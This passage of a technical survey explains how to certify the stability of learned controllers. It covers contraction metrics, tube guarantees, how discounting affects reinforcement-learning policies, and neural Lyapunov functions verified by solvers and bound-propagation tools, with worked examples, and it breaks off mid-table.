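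*An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"* (Manchester and Chaffey, 2017) corrects a slight error in the original theorem. Its counterexample, dx/dt = −x + x²u, meets the theorem's condition with M = 1, and x = 1 with u = 1 is a valid target. But the input has no effect at x = 0, so a system that starts there never leaves. The amendment adds a requirement that holds automatically if B has full rank at every state. All the examples in the original paper satisfy this requirement.

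Using such a metric takes a lot of computation, because the controller has to find the shortest path between the state and the reference while the system runs. Sun and colleagues instead trained two neural networks together, one for the controller and one for the inverse metric. Their training loss penalises violations of the contraction inequality at 130,000 randomly drawn combinations of state, reference and reference input, so training needs no simulated runs. With this penalty alone, the inequality held at about 1% of the points. Adding penalties based on Manchester and Slotine's conditions raised that to nearly 100%.

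They compared the result with a polynomial control contraction metric, nonlinear model predictive control and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The score below is the area under the curve of the tracking error, as a fraction of its starting value, at the 95th percentile of simulated trials. Lower scores are better.

| System | States | Sun and colleagues | Polynomial metric | Predictive control | PPO |
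|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| planar drone | 6 | 0.659 | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.735 |
| quadrotor | 9 | 0.772 | 1.103 | 0.977 | 1.416 |
| drone near the ground | 6 | 0.588 | – | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Segway | 4 | 0.704 | – | – | 1.408 |
| car | 4 | 0.290 | – | 0.509 | 0.275 |

PPO was slightly better on the car and much worse on the quadrotor. The learned controller took less than half a millisecond per step on all five systems, compared with 3 to 13 milliseconds for the polynomial metric and two seconds or more for predictive control.

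Tsukamoto and colleagues show that the tube also covers learning errors. If a network imitates a certified controller and its errors change dx/dt by at most ε, the tube's radius becomes proportional to w + ε. In the scalar example with k = 4, an ε of 0.1 widens the tube from 0.2 to 0.3. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) applies the idea to a ground vehicle, using a network that copies a slow predictive controller and a metric learned alongside it. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) includes the tube's size in the training objective. However, the guarantee requires the bound ε to hold throughout the region, which a small error on the training samples does not establish.

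### Proving contraction over a whole region

The same gap affects the contraction inequality, since Sun and colleagues enforce it only at samples. For the car, they tried to close the gap with a grid and a Lipschitz constant, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for Lyapunov functions. The constant was 616.8, so even if the relevant eigenvalue were −1 everywhere, every state would need a grid point within 0.0016 of it. They report that the check succeeded for tracking errors of up to 0.1 in each state variable, using a simpler controller than the one in the comparison. But this is not a proof, because they estimated one of the quantities used to compute the Lipschitz constant from 10,000 random points, and a maximum over samples can be too low.

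*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) replaces sampling with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. The method divides the region into boxes. For each box, it bounds every entry of the matrix in the contraction inequality and builds one constant matrix from these bounds. If that matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the inequality holds at every state in the box. Training lowers any positive eigenvalues and enlarges the region each time none remain.

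Davydov certified a neural controller for an inverted pendulum at angles up to 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. The motor could supply up to four times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues' motor could not recover the pendulum from beyond 30 degrees. For simplicity, Davydov's derivation sets the contraction rate to zero, which shows only that neighbouring trajectories do not separate. The tube needs a positive rate, which the same method can handle.

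Three months later, Harapanahalli and Coogan, with Davydov, moved from two state variables to ten. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a quantity as if it varied independently, which widens the ranges, so they rearranged the inequality to combine terms before multiplying them. In a scalar example, the usual formula gives an inconclusive range of −5.75 to 1.5, while the rearranged one gives −5 to 0, which proves contraction. They also needed to check only 1,024 extreme matrices per box instead of more than 10³⁰.

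Their system is a simulated quadrotor. The certified region covers 20 metres in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. Training took under eleven minutes on a desktop computer. If π is the learned policy, the tracking controller is

u = π(x) − π(x*) + u*,

which needs two evaluations of the network and no search for shortest paths. The law adds the signal u* − π(x*) to the ordinary closed loop. Because this signal pushes neighbouring trajectories equally, it leaves the distance between them unchanged, provided that the metric does not vary in the directions in which the inputs act.

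The proven tube is much smaller than one would expect from the region. The metric's eigenvalues lie between 1 and 50 and the rate is 0.1, so the overshoot factor is about 7 and the tube's radius is about 71 times w. The pitch limit is 0.39 radians, so no ball with a larger radius fits inside the region. Under the simplest version of the guarantee, the quadrotor must therefore start within 0.056 of its reference, in mixed units of metres, metres per second and radians, and disturbances must stay below about 0.0056. For an acceleration, that is less than a thousandth of gravity. A tube measured with the metric itself could be larger but is hard to compute.

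In simulation, the controller did far better than this, bringing the quadrotor to the reference from 100 random starts throughout the region, even when the trajectory left the region on the way. Harapanahalli and Coogan leave to future work a proof that the state stays in the certified region and limits on the control inputs.

### Reinforcement learning and trials on robots

A controller that satisfies the contraction inequality at each state need not have the smallest total error over a run. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, therefore use a learned metric to define the reward,

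R = 1/(1 + eᵀMe),

and train a policy with PPO to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k as much as one now. They prove that an optimal policy makes the tracking error converge to zero for any γ between 0 and 1, if some contracting policy exists.

Let c = 1 − R be the cost, and suppose some policy multiplies c by at most ρ < 1 at every step. Its total discounted cost from state s is at most c(s)/(1 − γρ), so the optimal total cost V(s) is no larger. Since V(s) = c(s) + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state under the optimal policy, V(s′) ≤ ρV(s). The optimal total cost V is therefore a Lyapunov function for the error.

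Both conditions are demanding. PPO only approximates an optimal policy, and much of what a designer would want to prove is that a contracting policy exists. Exponential convergence without overshoot also requires γ to be below e^(2λΔt) − 1, where Δt is the length of a step and λ is the rate at which the contracting policy lowers c. With λ = 1 and steps of 0.05 seconds, this bound is 0.105, but reinforcement learning commonly uses values near 0.99.

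Cho and colleagues also state a probabilistic bound for policies trained on an inaccurate model, but as written it guarantees little. It limits the ratio of the square root of the summed squared errors to the number of steps, and for any bounded error this ratio tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

The hardware trials are better evidence that the approach tolerates modelling error. Cho and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a wheeled TurtleBot3, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged walking robot. They report better tracking than with the other methods they tested. This supports using the reward for training, but it does not certify a tube for any of the three robots.

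### Tube-based predictive control

Model predictive control used tubes long before researchers trained neural networks to represent metrics. In the usual form, which Brunke and colleagues describe and Aswani and colleagues use, a fixed linear feedback u = u* + K(x − x*) keeps the true state near a path planned under tightened constraints. The planner's model is usually linear, so the error equation doesn't depend on the reference, and the same tube works for every plan.

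In the clipped system with disturbances of up to 0.2 and u = u* − 2e, the error obeys de/dt = −e + d. The tube has radius 0.2, and keeping the state inside it may take up to 0.4 of the actuator's range. The planner must therefore keep u* between −0.6 and 0.6, which reduces the largest swing it can plan at ω = 1 from 0.71 to 0.42. Raising the gain from 2 to 5 shrinks the tube's radius to 0.05 and the feedback's maximum use of the actuator to 0.25, which leaves more of the range for the planner.

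The quadrotor certificate has no such explicit allowance for actuator limits. If correcting an error takes more thrust than the motors can produce, the contraction inequality no longer describes the real machine. Predictive control with a linear model, by contrast, must treat all nonlinearity as disturbance, so a strongly nonlinear machine needs a wide tube. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe planners that combine the two methods by using a contraction metric to compute the tube and then planning within it.

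## Whether reinforcement learning produces stable policies

The tracking controllers above had contraction built into their training or their reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning only searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Even if the reward is highest at the goal, the best policy may not bring the system there and keep it there. This depends largely on the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

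### The total cost as a Lyapunov function

Write the reward as a cost l(x, u) to be minimised, zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Without discounting, let J(x) be the total cost that a policy runs up from state x. The total consists of the cost of the current step and the total from the next state x′, so

J(x′) = J(x) − l(x, π(x)).

J therefore falls at every step until the system reaches the goal. It is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, so if it is also finite and continuous, it is a Lyapunov function on any bounded sublevel set. Berkenkamp and colleagues relied on this fact, as did So and Fan. The policy need not be optimal, because J satisfies the same equation for any policy with a finite total cost.

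The cost must be zero at the goal. An arm held out horizontally needs a steady torque, so if the cost includes the squared torque, every policy that holds the arm there has an infinite total cost. The designer can avoid this by penalising only the difference between the applied torque and the holding torque.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor below 1 the equation becomes J(x) = l + γJ(x′), or

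J(x′) = (J(x) − l)/γ.

With discounting, the total J falls from one step to the next only if the current step's contribution, l, is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). When the discount factor γ is 0.99, l must be more than 1% of J(x).

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, take up an example from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. The next state is 2x + u and the cost is x² + u², with no actuator limits. The optimal total has the form J = px². Minimising x² + u² + γp(2x + u)² over u gives

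x′ = 2x/(1 + γp), with p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp).

The state shrinks exactly when γp is greater than 1. At γp = 1, the second equation gives p = 3, so the threshold is γ = 1/3.

| Discount factor | Optimal action | Factor that multiplies the state at each step | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.62x | 0.38 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | −1.58x | 0.42 | 4.16 |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72 | 3.56 |
| 1/3 | −x | 1 | 3 |
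| 0.2 | −0.62x | 1.38 | 2.24 |

At γ = 0.2 the optimal policy lets the state grow by 38% per step. The cost per step grows by a factor of 1.91, but the discount gives each step a fifth of the weight of the one before, so the total is finite. The policy in the first row would bring the state to zero, but its total cost at γ = 0.2 would be 3.73, compared with 2.24 for the optimal policy. A learning algorithm that worked perfectly would therefore learn the unstable policy.

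de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, explain the failure for linear systems with quadratic costs. The discounted total is a Lyapunov function for a different system, in which the state also shrinks by a factor of √γ at every step. At γ = 0.2 that system multiplies the state by 0.62 and converges, while the real one diverges.

Another example, a system with two states, is stable when the controller does nothing. For γ below 0.02, the optimal policy applies almost no control and the system stays stable. Between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal policy makes the system unstable, and above 0.12 the system is stable again. Raising γ a little can therefore destabilize a system, although a value close enough to 1 always gives stability for such systems.

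How close the discount factor γ must be to 1 depends on the length of a time step. For dx/dt = x + u with the same cost and no actuator limits, the optimal policy stabilises the system only if the discount rate is below 2 per unit of time. With steps of 0.05, γ must exceed about 0.905, so the common choice of 0.99 is high enough. With steps of 0.001, γ must exceed 0.998, and an optimal policy trained with 0.99 lets the state diverge.

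Postoyan and colleagues prove a weaker property for general nonlinear systems, under assumptions about controllability and the cost. For any bounded set of starting states and any tolerance, the state comes within that tolerance of the goal if γ is close enough to 1. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to random disturbances. It proves recurrence, meaning that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the goal but may leave it in between.

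### Certificates that let V rise

In the example above, an engineer can compute the factor that multiplies the state to check stability. A nonlinear system has no such factor, so the engineer needs a test based on J. The test of Postoyan and colleagues adds a quadratic term to J and then checks a matrix inequality. In the example, it succeeds only for γ above 0.809, far above the true threshold of 1/3.

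The gap between 0.809 and 1/3 comes from crude bounds. The change in J over one step is ((1 − γ)J − l)/γ. In this example, the test in effect replaces J with its larger undiscounted value, 4.24x², and l/γ with the smaller x². The resulting upper bound is negative only if 4.24(1 − γ)/γ is below 1, which requires γ above 0.809. A newer test by de Brusse and colleagues keeps more information and recovers 1/3 exactly. In their two-state example, it works for γ from 0.30 up, while an older test needs 0.97.

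Long and colleagues relax the requirement itself. A generalised Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, as usual, but it need not fall at every step. Let x₁, …, x_M be the next M states. The condition is

(1/M)(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x),

where the weights σ are non-negative, average at least 1 and may depend on x. If every V(xᵢ) were as large as V(x), the left side would be at least V(x). So at least one of the next M states has a lower V than the current one. Starting again from that state gives a sequence of ever lower values at most M steps apart. In between, the state cannot go far, because the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous.

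The system

x₁(t+1) = 2x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₁(t)

shows what this gains. Every two steps multiply the state by 0.4, so it converges. But V = x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 4 in the first step from (0, 1), then falls to 0.16. With weights 0.2 and 1.8, the average is 0.54, which is below 1, and the condition holds from every other state too. An ordinary Lyapunov function also exists, namely V(x) + 0.9V(x′). With constant weights one can always build one by adding up V over the coming steps in this way, so the relaxed condition mainly makes a certificate easier to find.

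The relaxation weakens the safety guarantee because a sublevel set of V is no longer forward invariant. V may rise for a few steps, and the state may leave the set. Long and colleagues prove that trajectories starting in the set still converge, but a designer who wants to keep the state away from an obstacle has to bound these excursions separately.

For the example with 2x + u, they report that a two-step condition with weights 1.54 and 0.46 lowers the certified threshold from 0.809 to 0.623, and that longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. The theorem behind these figures has a sign error in one term as printed. With all the weight on the second step, its printed conditions also hold at γ = 0.2, where the state diverges. The conclusion for γ above 0.623 is still true, since the policy stabilises the system whenever γ exceeds 1/3, but the theorem should not be used to certify other systems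 until someone corrects it. The general result on generalised Lyapunov functions does not depend on this theorem.

### Certifying a policy after training

Long and colleagues apply the relaxed condition to policies that standard algorithms have already trained. These algorithms also learn an estimate of J, which serves as a first guess at V. A second neural network φ supplies a correction:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖².

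The subtractions make V zero at the goal, and the last term, with a small β, makes it positive elsewhere. A third network outputs the weights σ for each state. Training runs the policy from random starts for M steps and penalises any violation of the condition. It updates φ and σ but not the policy.

They tested two simulated tasks, a pendulum from the Gymnasium collection and a cart-pole from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both must swing up from hanging. The pendulum's motor can supply only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so it has to swing back and forth, which makes it hard to find a V that falls at every step. They used M = 15 for the pendulum and 20 for the cart-pole. The policies came from PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model. They left PPO out of the cart-pole test because its policy failed from some starting positions.

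The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole. If the test states are independent random draws, then with 95% confidence, violations occupy less than about 0.03% of the sampled region for the pendulum and 0.0003% for the cart-pole, though there may still be some. The tests also excluded a ball around the goal, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole, because trained policies often settle near the goal instead of on it. The results are therefore evidence that the state keeps returning to that ball, which is a weaker property than asymptotic stability.

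The formally verified results concern other controllers. Long and colleagues trained small networks, with layers only eight units wide, together with their certificates. They then used a verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over whole regions, to prove the condition at every state in a sublevel set. The certified sets covered these shares of the region under study:

| System | State variables | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
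|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 2 | 7% | 13% | 16% |
| vehicle following a path | 2 | 61% | 65% | 66% |
| planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The relaxed condition doubled the certified region for the pendulum but barely helped the quadrotor, and verification took longer. This pendulum is also much easier to control than the one in the sampled tests, because its motor can supply about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying ordinary reinforcement-learning policies together with learned weights is still too hard for existing tools, and that they have not tried their method on humanoids.

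### Rewarding stability during training

Another approach changes the training to make a stable policy more likely. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early version for systems without a known model. The algorithm learns a function L alongside the policy and uses sampled transitions to decrease L on average. The guarantee is mean-square stability, meaning that the average squared distance from the goal tends to zero.

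The theorem replaces infinitely many conditions, one for each state, by a single average over all the states that the system visits. But it needs infinitely many samples. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, set out to give a probability of stability from M trajectories of T steps each. They require the average of

L(next state) − L(state) + αc(state)

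over all the samples to be at most −ε, where c is the squared distance from the goal up to a fixed limit. They also require T to be large compared with 1/ε.

No data can meet both requirements as printed. Along a trajectory, all the L terms cancel except the first and last. If B is the largest value that the bounds on L allow, the average cannot be lower than −B/T, so the first requirement limits T to at most B/ε. The second requires T to be greater than B/ε. In the cart-pole experiment, T was 250, but the stated settings would require at least 150,000.

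In the experiment, Han and colleagues' new algorithm brought the cart-pole to rest from several starts. REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that only minimises the total cost, left the cart away from its target and the pole oscillating. Han and colleagues point out that a system's stability cannot be judged from its return.

*Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) reduces the data needed to train a policy with a learned Lyapunov function L. Earlier methods that learned L directly could use only transitions from the current policy, because older transitions show whether L fell under an earlier policy. Gill and Constantiescu let L depend on the action as well as the state. For a stored transition from s to s′ under action a, they compare L(s, a) with L(s′, π(s′)), where π is the current policy. Training then penalizes the policy whenever L falls more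 slowly than a set rate.

In Gill and Constantiescu's tests on a simulated pendulum, SAC with this penalty learned in fewer steps than the four algorithms they compared it with, and in a sample run it settled closest to upright. PPO with the penalty tracked a simulated quadrotor's reference more accurately than plain PPO. The learned Lyapunov function L still rose at some states on the pendulum's trajectories, though less often than with the earlier methods. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that they have no stability proof for their algorithms and have not tested them on hardware. *MSACL* (2025) trains its Lyapunov function on sequences of several transitions and labels each sample by whether it meets a condition for exponential stability, but its loss is also computed from samples.

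A small penalty on sampled states does not prove stability, because a rare violation can affect many starting states. Take the clipped example dx/dt = x + u, and suppose that a learned policy matches u = −2x except within 0.0005 of x = 0.1, where it outputs −0.05. V = x² then rises in only 0.05% of the interval from −1 to 1. A random sample of 1,000 states has about a 60% chance of missing the fault, which would make the sampled penalty zero. Yet every trajectory that starts between 0.1 and 1 stops near 0.1 and never reaches zero, although simulated runs would reveal this particular fault. Training can also favor a policy that violates the condition if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Kushwaha and Biron list as open problems whether certificates remain valid under function approximation and under a shift in the states the system visits.

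A designer who already knows a suitable Lyapunov function V can prove more. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the cost

l = βV(x) + ρ·max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + λV(x)),

which charges for being far from the goal and for letting V fall by less than a fraction λ. Suppose some controller achieves that fall everywhere. It never pays the second charge, so Cho and colleagues' argument for their tracking reward carries over, with βV in place of their cost. For the optimal total J it gives

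J(x′) ≤ (1 − λ)J(x).

The optimal policy is exponentially stable near the goal for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, because the cost does not penalize control effort and delaying a correction therefore has no benefit. In practice, engineers add an effort penalty, and stability is then guaranteed only when γ is large enough.

The theorem covers optimal policies, but PPO finds approximate ones. Olkin and colleagues show that if the learned actions stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones, the closed loop is input-to-state stable, so the state ends up near the goal. They do not prove that any trained network stays within such a distance. For a simple system with a position and a speed, a PPO policy stayed within the theoretical bound from all 2,000 sampled starts. They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to converge to a walking gait from standing, but the proof does not cover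 foot impacts.

### Robust robots without certificates

Many engineers who build walking robots train policies without certificates, in a simulator that randomizes the masses, friction, motor strengths and delays for each run and often adds random pushes. A policy that earns a high reward across these variations has to cope with many different models, and the real robot may well lie among them. A Lyapunov certificate usually covers one model or a small set around it, and nobody can yet compute one for a machine as complex as a humanoid.

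Olkin and colleagues, who come from control theory, call reinforcement learning the de facto method for humanoid locomotion and describe its robustness and ease of deployment as unmatched in practice. They note that real humanoids have already walked outdoors using related policies, but that stability analysis of such policies is lacking. Cho and colleagues' policies ran on three real robots without further training. These results show that policies trained in simulation can work on real machines, but not how much the randomisation contributed.

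Randomised training still optimises an average and does not remove the problem with discounting. Suppose the next state is 2x + m·u, where the actuator's strength m is 0.8, 1 or 1.2 with equal probability, and take γ = 0.4, an unusually low value that makes the effect easy to see. The optimal policy for m = 1 alone is u = −1.13x, which fails to stabilise the weakest actuator. Training on all three strengths raises the best fixed gain to 1.17, but with the weakest actuator the state still grows by 6% per step. A gain of 2 would stabilise all three, but its average discounted cost is higher.

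Policies that earn a high reward can still produce unpredictable motion. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast neighbouring trajectories separate under trained policies. A tiny difference between trajectories grows as e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If the largest exponent is negative, neighbouring trajectories converge, as in a contracting system. If it is positive and the motion stays bounded, the motion is chaotic.

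In one study, policies trained with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks all earned far more reward than doing nothing. SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, had negative Lyapunov exponents on the three simple tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart, so small differences in the state shrank over time. Dreamer V3, which learns a model and trains inside it, was mildly chaotic even on these tasks, but kept the state circling in a region of high reward. All three algorithms were chaotic on the walking, running and standing tasks. In one run of a walker, changing the initial angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different motion after 50 steps and a different total reward.

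The result shows that reward alone does not make trajectories converge, even in a simulator without noise. It does not refute the practitioners' case, because these policies were trained without randomisation and a walker can move chaotically without falling. Young and Pugeault reduced the chaos in Dreamer V3 by penalising the separation of trajectories.

Trials on real robots give statistical evidence about the conditions in which they took place. If a robot runs for 1,000 hours without a fall, and falls would occur independently at a constant rate, the rate is below about one in 330 hours with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a fall. A rate of one in 10,000 hours may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that can fall without hurting anyone, but Stein's aircraft designers installed several copies of electronics that already failed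 no more often than that. The estimate also does not cover floors, loads or faults that were absent from the trials.

Slow instability is particularly hard to catch. If a closed loop multiplies a small error by 1.001 at every step, an error of 0.001 grows to only 0.0027 after 1,000 steps and takes about 6,900 steps to reach 1. Randomising the simulator does not help if every run ends before then. Longer runs would expose the instability. An engineer can also detect it without running the robot, by computing the eigenvalues of the closed loop at the equilibrium.

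## Neural Lyapunov functions and machine-checked regions of attraction, 2018 to 2026

Checking a Lyapunov function V only at sampled states can miss states where V rises, so a computer has to prove that V falls at every state in a region. Since 2018, researchers have jointly trained controllers and Lyapunov functions with this proof in mind. The proofs assume the model of the system is exact.

Proofs of this kind are older than neural controllers. If the dynamics, the controller and V are all polynomials, an optimisation program can try to write the decrease in V as a sum of squares, which is never negative. Take dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x². The decrease is 2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative beyond x = 1, so it cannot be a sum of squares. But for any ρ between 0 and 1,

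−dV/dt = 2(1 − ρ)x² + 2x²(ρ − V).

Where V is below ρ, the first term is positive away from zero and the second is never negative, so the set V < ρ lies in the region of attraction. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, note that such methods gave rigorous guarantees for linear and polynomial controllers. But most neural networks are not polynomials, and the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree eight, the program has to find a matrix with 15 rows for two state variables and 1,820 rows for twelve.

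### Training with counterexamples

In 2018 Spencer Richards, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause replaced the polynomial Lyapunov function with V(x) = ‖φ(x)‖², where φ is a neural network. They built every layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. V is therefore zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, and it remains only to prove that V decreases along the system's trajectories. They kept the controller fixed and trained V to fit its region of attraction.

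A year later Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained the controller as well. Their method repeats three steps.

1. Training adjusts the controller and V to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at a finite set of states.
2. A solver searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If the solver finds one, that state joins the training set and training resumes. If the solver proves that none exists, the method stops.

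The solver, dReal, determines whether a formula has a solution, up to a small tolerance δ. It can handle formulas that contain sines and exponentials. If it reports that no violation exists, none does. Some of the counterexamples it reports are false alarms, because the state satisfies the conditions by a margin smaller than δ.

According to Yang and colleagues, solvers of this type could handle only simple controllers, and Chang's method had trouble with more than two state variables. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that Chang's controller did not have to output the action that holds the system at the goal. The goal therefore need not have been an equilibrium, and the proof of convergence to it was unsound. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the control action π(x) − π(x*) + u*, clipped to the actuator's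 limits, where π is the neural network, x* is the goal and u* is the holding action. At the goal, this equals u* for any network weights.

In 2021 Hongkai Dai and co-authors replaced the solver with mixed-integer programming. Their networks used leaky ReLU activations, which have one slope for positive inputs and a smaller one for negative inputs. A yes-or-no variable records whether each input is positive or negative. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find the state that most violates the Lyapunov condition. A network with 50 such activations has about 10¹⁵ combinations, but the method can discard most of them in large groups. However, the dynamics must also be piecewise linear. Dai and co-authors used networks to approximate the dynamics of a pendulum and of quadrotors in two and three dimensions, so their proofs apply to these approximations.

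### Bounding a function over a box

Yang and colleagues instead used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that had already worked well on large image classifiers. It handles general nonlinear functions, including sines, by computing bounds that hold throughout a box of states. These bounds are quick to compute but may be loose. If a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and computes new bounds for each part, a procedure called branch-and-bound.

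Suppose that the next state is 0.5x and V = x². V then changes by 0.25x² − x², which is negative for every nonzero x. The simplest bound takes the largest value of the first term and the smallest value of the second, as if x could differ between them:

| Box | Largest 0.25x² | Smallest x² | Upper bound on the change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.141 | 0.25 | −0.109 |
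| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.3125 |

The bound over the whole box is 0, which does not prove that V falls. Splitting the box at 0.75 gives a negative bound on each half, which proves that V falls at every state from 0.5 to 1.

The verifier usually does better because it bounds each term by a straight line in x, which accounts for both terms sharing the same x. Between 0.5 and 1, the first term lies below the line 0.375x − 0.125, which joins its end points. The second lies above 1.5x − 0.5625, its tangent at 0.75. The change in V is therefore at most 0.4375 − 1.125x, which is never more than −0.125 on the box, so the verifier can prove that V decreases without having to split the box.

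*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method extends to networks. For an input z between −1 and 1, a ReLU, max(0, z), lies below (z + 1)/2 and above αz for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier bounds every activation between two such lines and combines them, working back from the output to the input, into a linear function of the state that bounds the whole expression, including the dynamics, the controller and V. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and the verifier can tune the slopes α to tighten the bound.

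The verifier first searches for a counterexample. It starts from many states in the box and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. If it finds no counterexample, it computes one bound for the whole box and then starts splitting it. It often splits along the variable for which the slope of the bound times the width of the box is largest, since that variable contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

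### The box around the equilibrium

Splitting boxes more finely cannot make the check conclusive on a box that contains the equilibrium. In the example, the upper bound on the change in V over a box from 0 to h is 0.25h² − 0, which is positive however small h is. Linear bounds do not help either, because the change in V is exactly zero at the equilibrium. Any looseness there makes the upper bound positive, and a bound that is exact at that point is still loose near it.

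A verifier can certify boxes close to the equilibrium but not one that contains it. With the simple bound, a box from l to h passes whenever h is less than 2l, so ten boxes cover everything from 0.001 to 1.

One remedy is to allow a small error. In a discrete-time example, Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial requires V to fall by a tenth at each step, but lets it miss this target by up to 10⁻⁶. V then keeps falling until it is at most about 10⁻⁵. If V is the squared distance, the state ends up within about 0.003 of the equilibrium.

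For continuous time, the proof leaves out the sublevel set V < c₁ and shows that V decreases along trajectories wherever it is between c₁ and a larger value c₂. It also shows that trajectories cannot leave through the sides of the box. Every trajectory that starts in the larger sublevel set therefore enters the smaller one in finite time and stays there. This is an ultimate bound, like those proved for systems with disturbances, but it does not establish asymptotic stability.

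An engineer can sometimes prove by hand that V falls in the small set around the equilibrium that the machine check omits. For example, if the next state is 0.5x + x² and V = x², the ratio of the next value of V to the current one is (0.5 + x)². This is at most 0.36 for x between −0.1 and 0.1, so V falls at every nonzero state in that interval, including those arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. With several state variables, the engineer can use the linear approximation at the equilibrium, provided they also bound its error throughout the omitted set.

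The set of states omitted from the check has to be small, and a mistake here can invalidate a proof. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in the code for an earlier method, *discrete-time neural Lyapunov control* by Junlin Wu and co-authors. For a planar aircraft with six state variables, the code should have omitted only states in which all six variables were below 0.1 in magnitude, but it omitted every state in which at least one was. With each variable ranging from −1 to 1, this omitted 47% of the region instead of one millionth. After Wu and co-authors corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get it to finish training for this aircraft.

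### Requiring a decrease only inside the certified region

Earlier methods first proved that V falls along trajectories throughout a chosen box, then took the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside it. The first step is often impossible because V rises in part of the box. In the clipped example, V = |x| rises along trajectories beyond x = 1, so the proof fails for a box from −1.2 to 1.2, even though every trajectory that starts with |x| < 1 converges.

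Yang and colleagues changed the condition. For every state x in the box B, with next state x′, they require that

either V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Here κ sets how fast V must fall. The condition holds automatically where V is at least ρ, so in the clipped example with ρ = 0.95, the verifier does not have to check states beyond 0.95. The certified region is the set of states in B with V below ρ. Sum-of-squares methods had already required the decrease only within a sublevel set, through the factor ρ − V, but neural methods had been unable to do this because their verifiers accepted only boxes.

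Requiring x′ to stay in B rules out a problem in discrete time, where a state can jump over the edge of the box to a place where V is low but the proof doesn't apply. It also allows the certified region to extend to the sides of the box. Yang and colleagues give the example of two state variables that both shrink by a tenth at every step, with V = ‖x‖² and a box from −1 to 1 in each variable. The older methods certify only the disc of radius 1, while the new condition certifies the entire square, which is 27% larger. The gain can be much greater in higher dimensions, because a ball fills less of the box around it as the dimension grows.

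To find the largest ρ, they run the verifier repeatedly, first scaling ρ up or down until one value passes and another fails, then halving the gap between the two. Training follows the same three steps as Chang's, except that the counterexamples come from the gradient search, which takes little compute, and the verifier runs only after training has finished. To enlarge the region, training also pushes V below ρ at a set of chosen states a little outside it. A penalty on large weights keeps the networks' outputs from changing too sharply as their inputs change, which makes their bounds tighter.

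For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, training with the older condition failed. The gradient search always found counterexamples, because V cannot decrease throughout a box that extends beyond the region of attraction. With the new condition, training succeeded and the proof took 1.1 hours. The following table gives the verification times and the boxes that contain the certified regions.

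| System | Variables | Extent of the box in each direction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 2 | 12 in angle and speed | 33 s |
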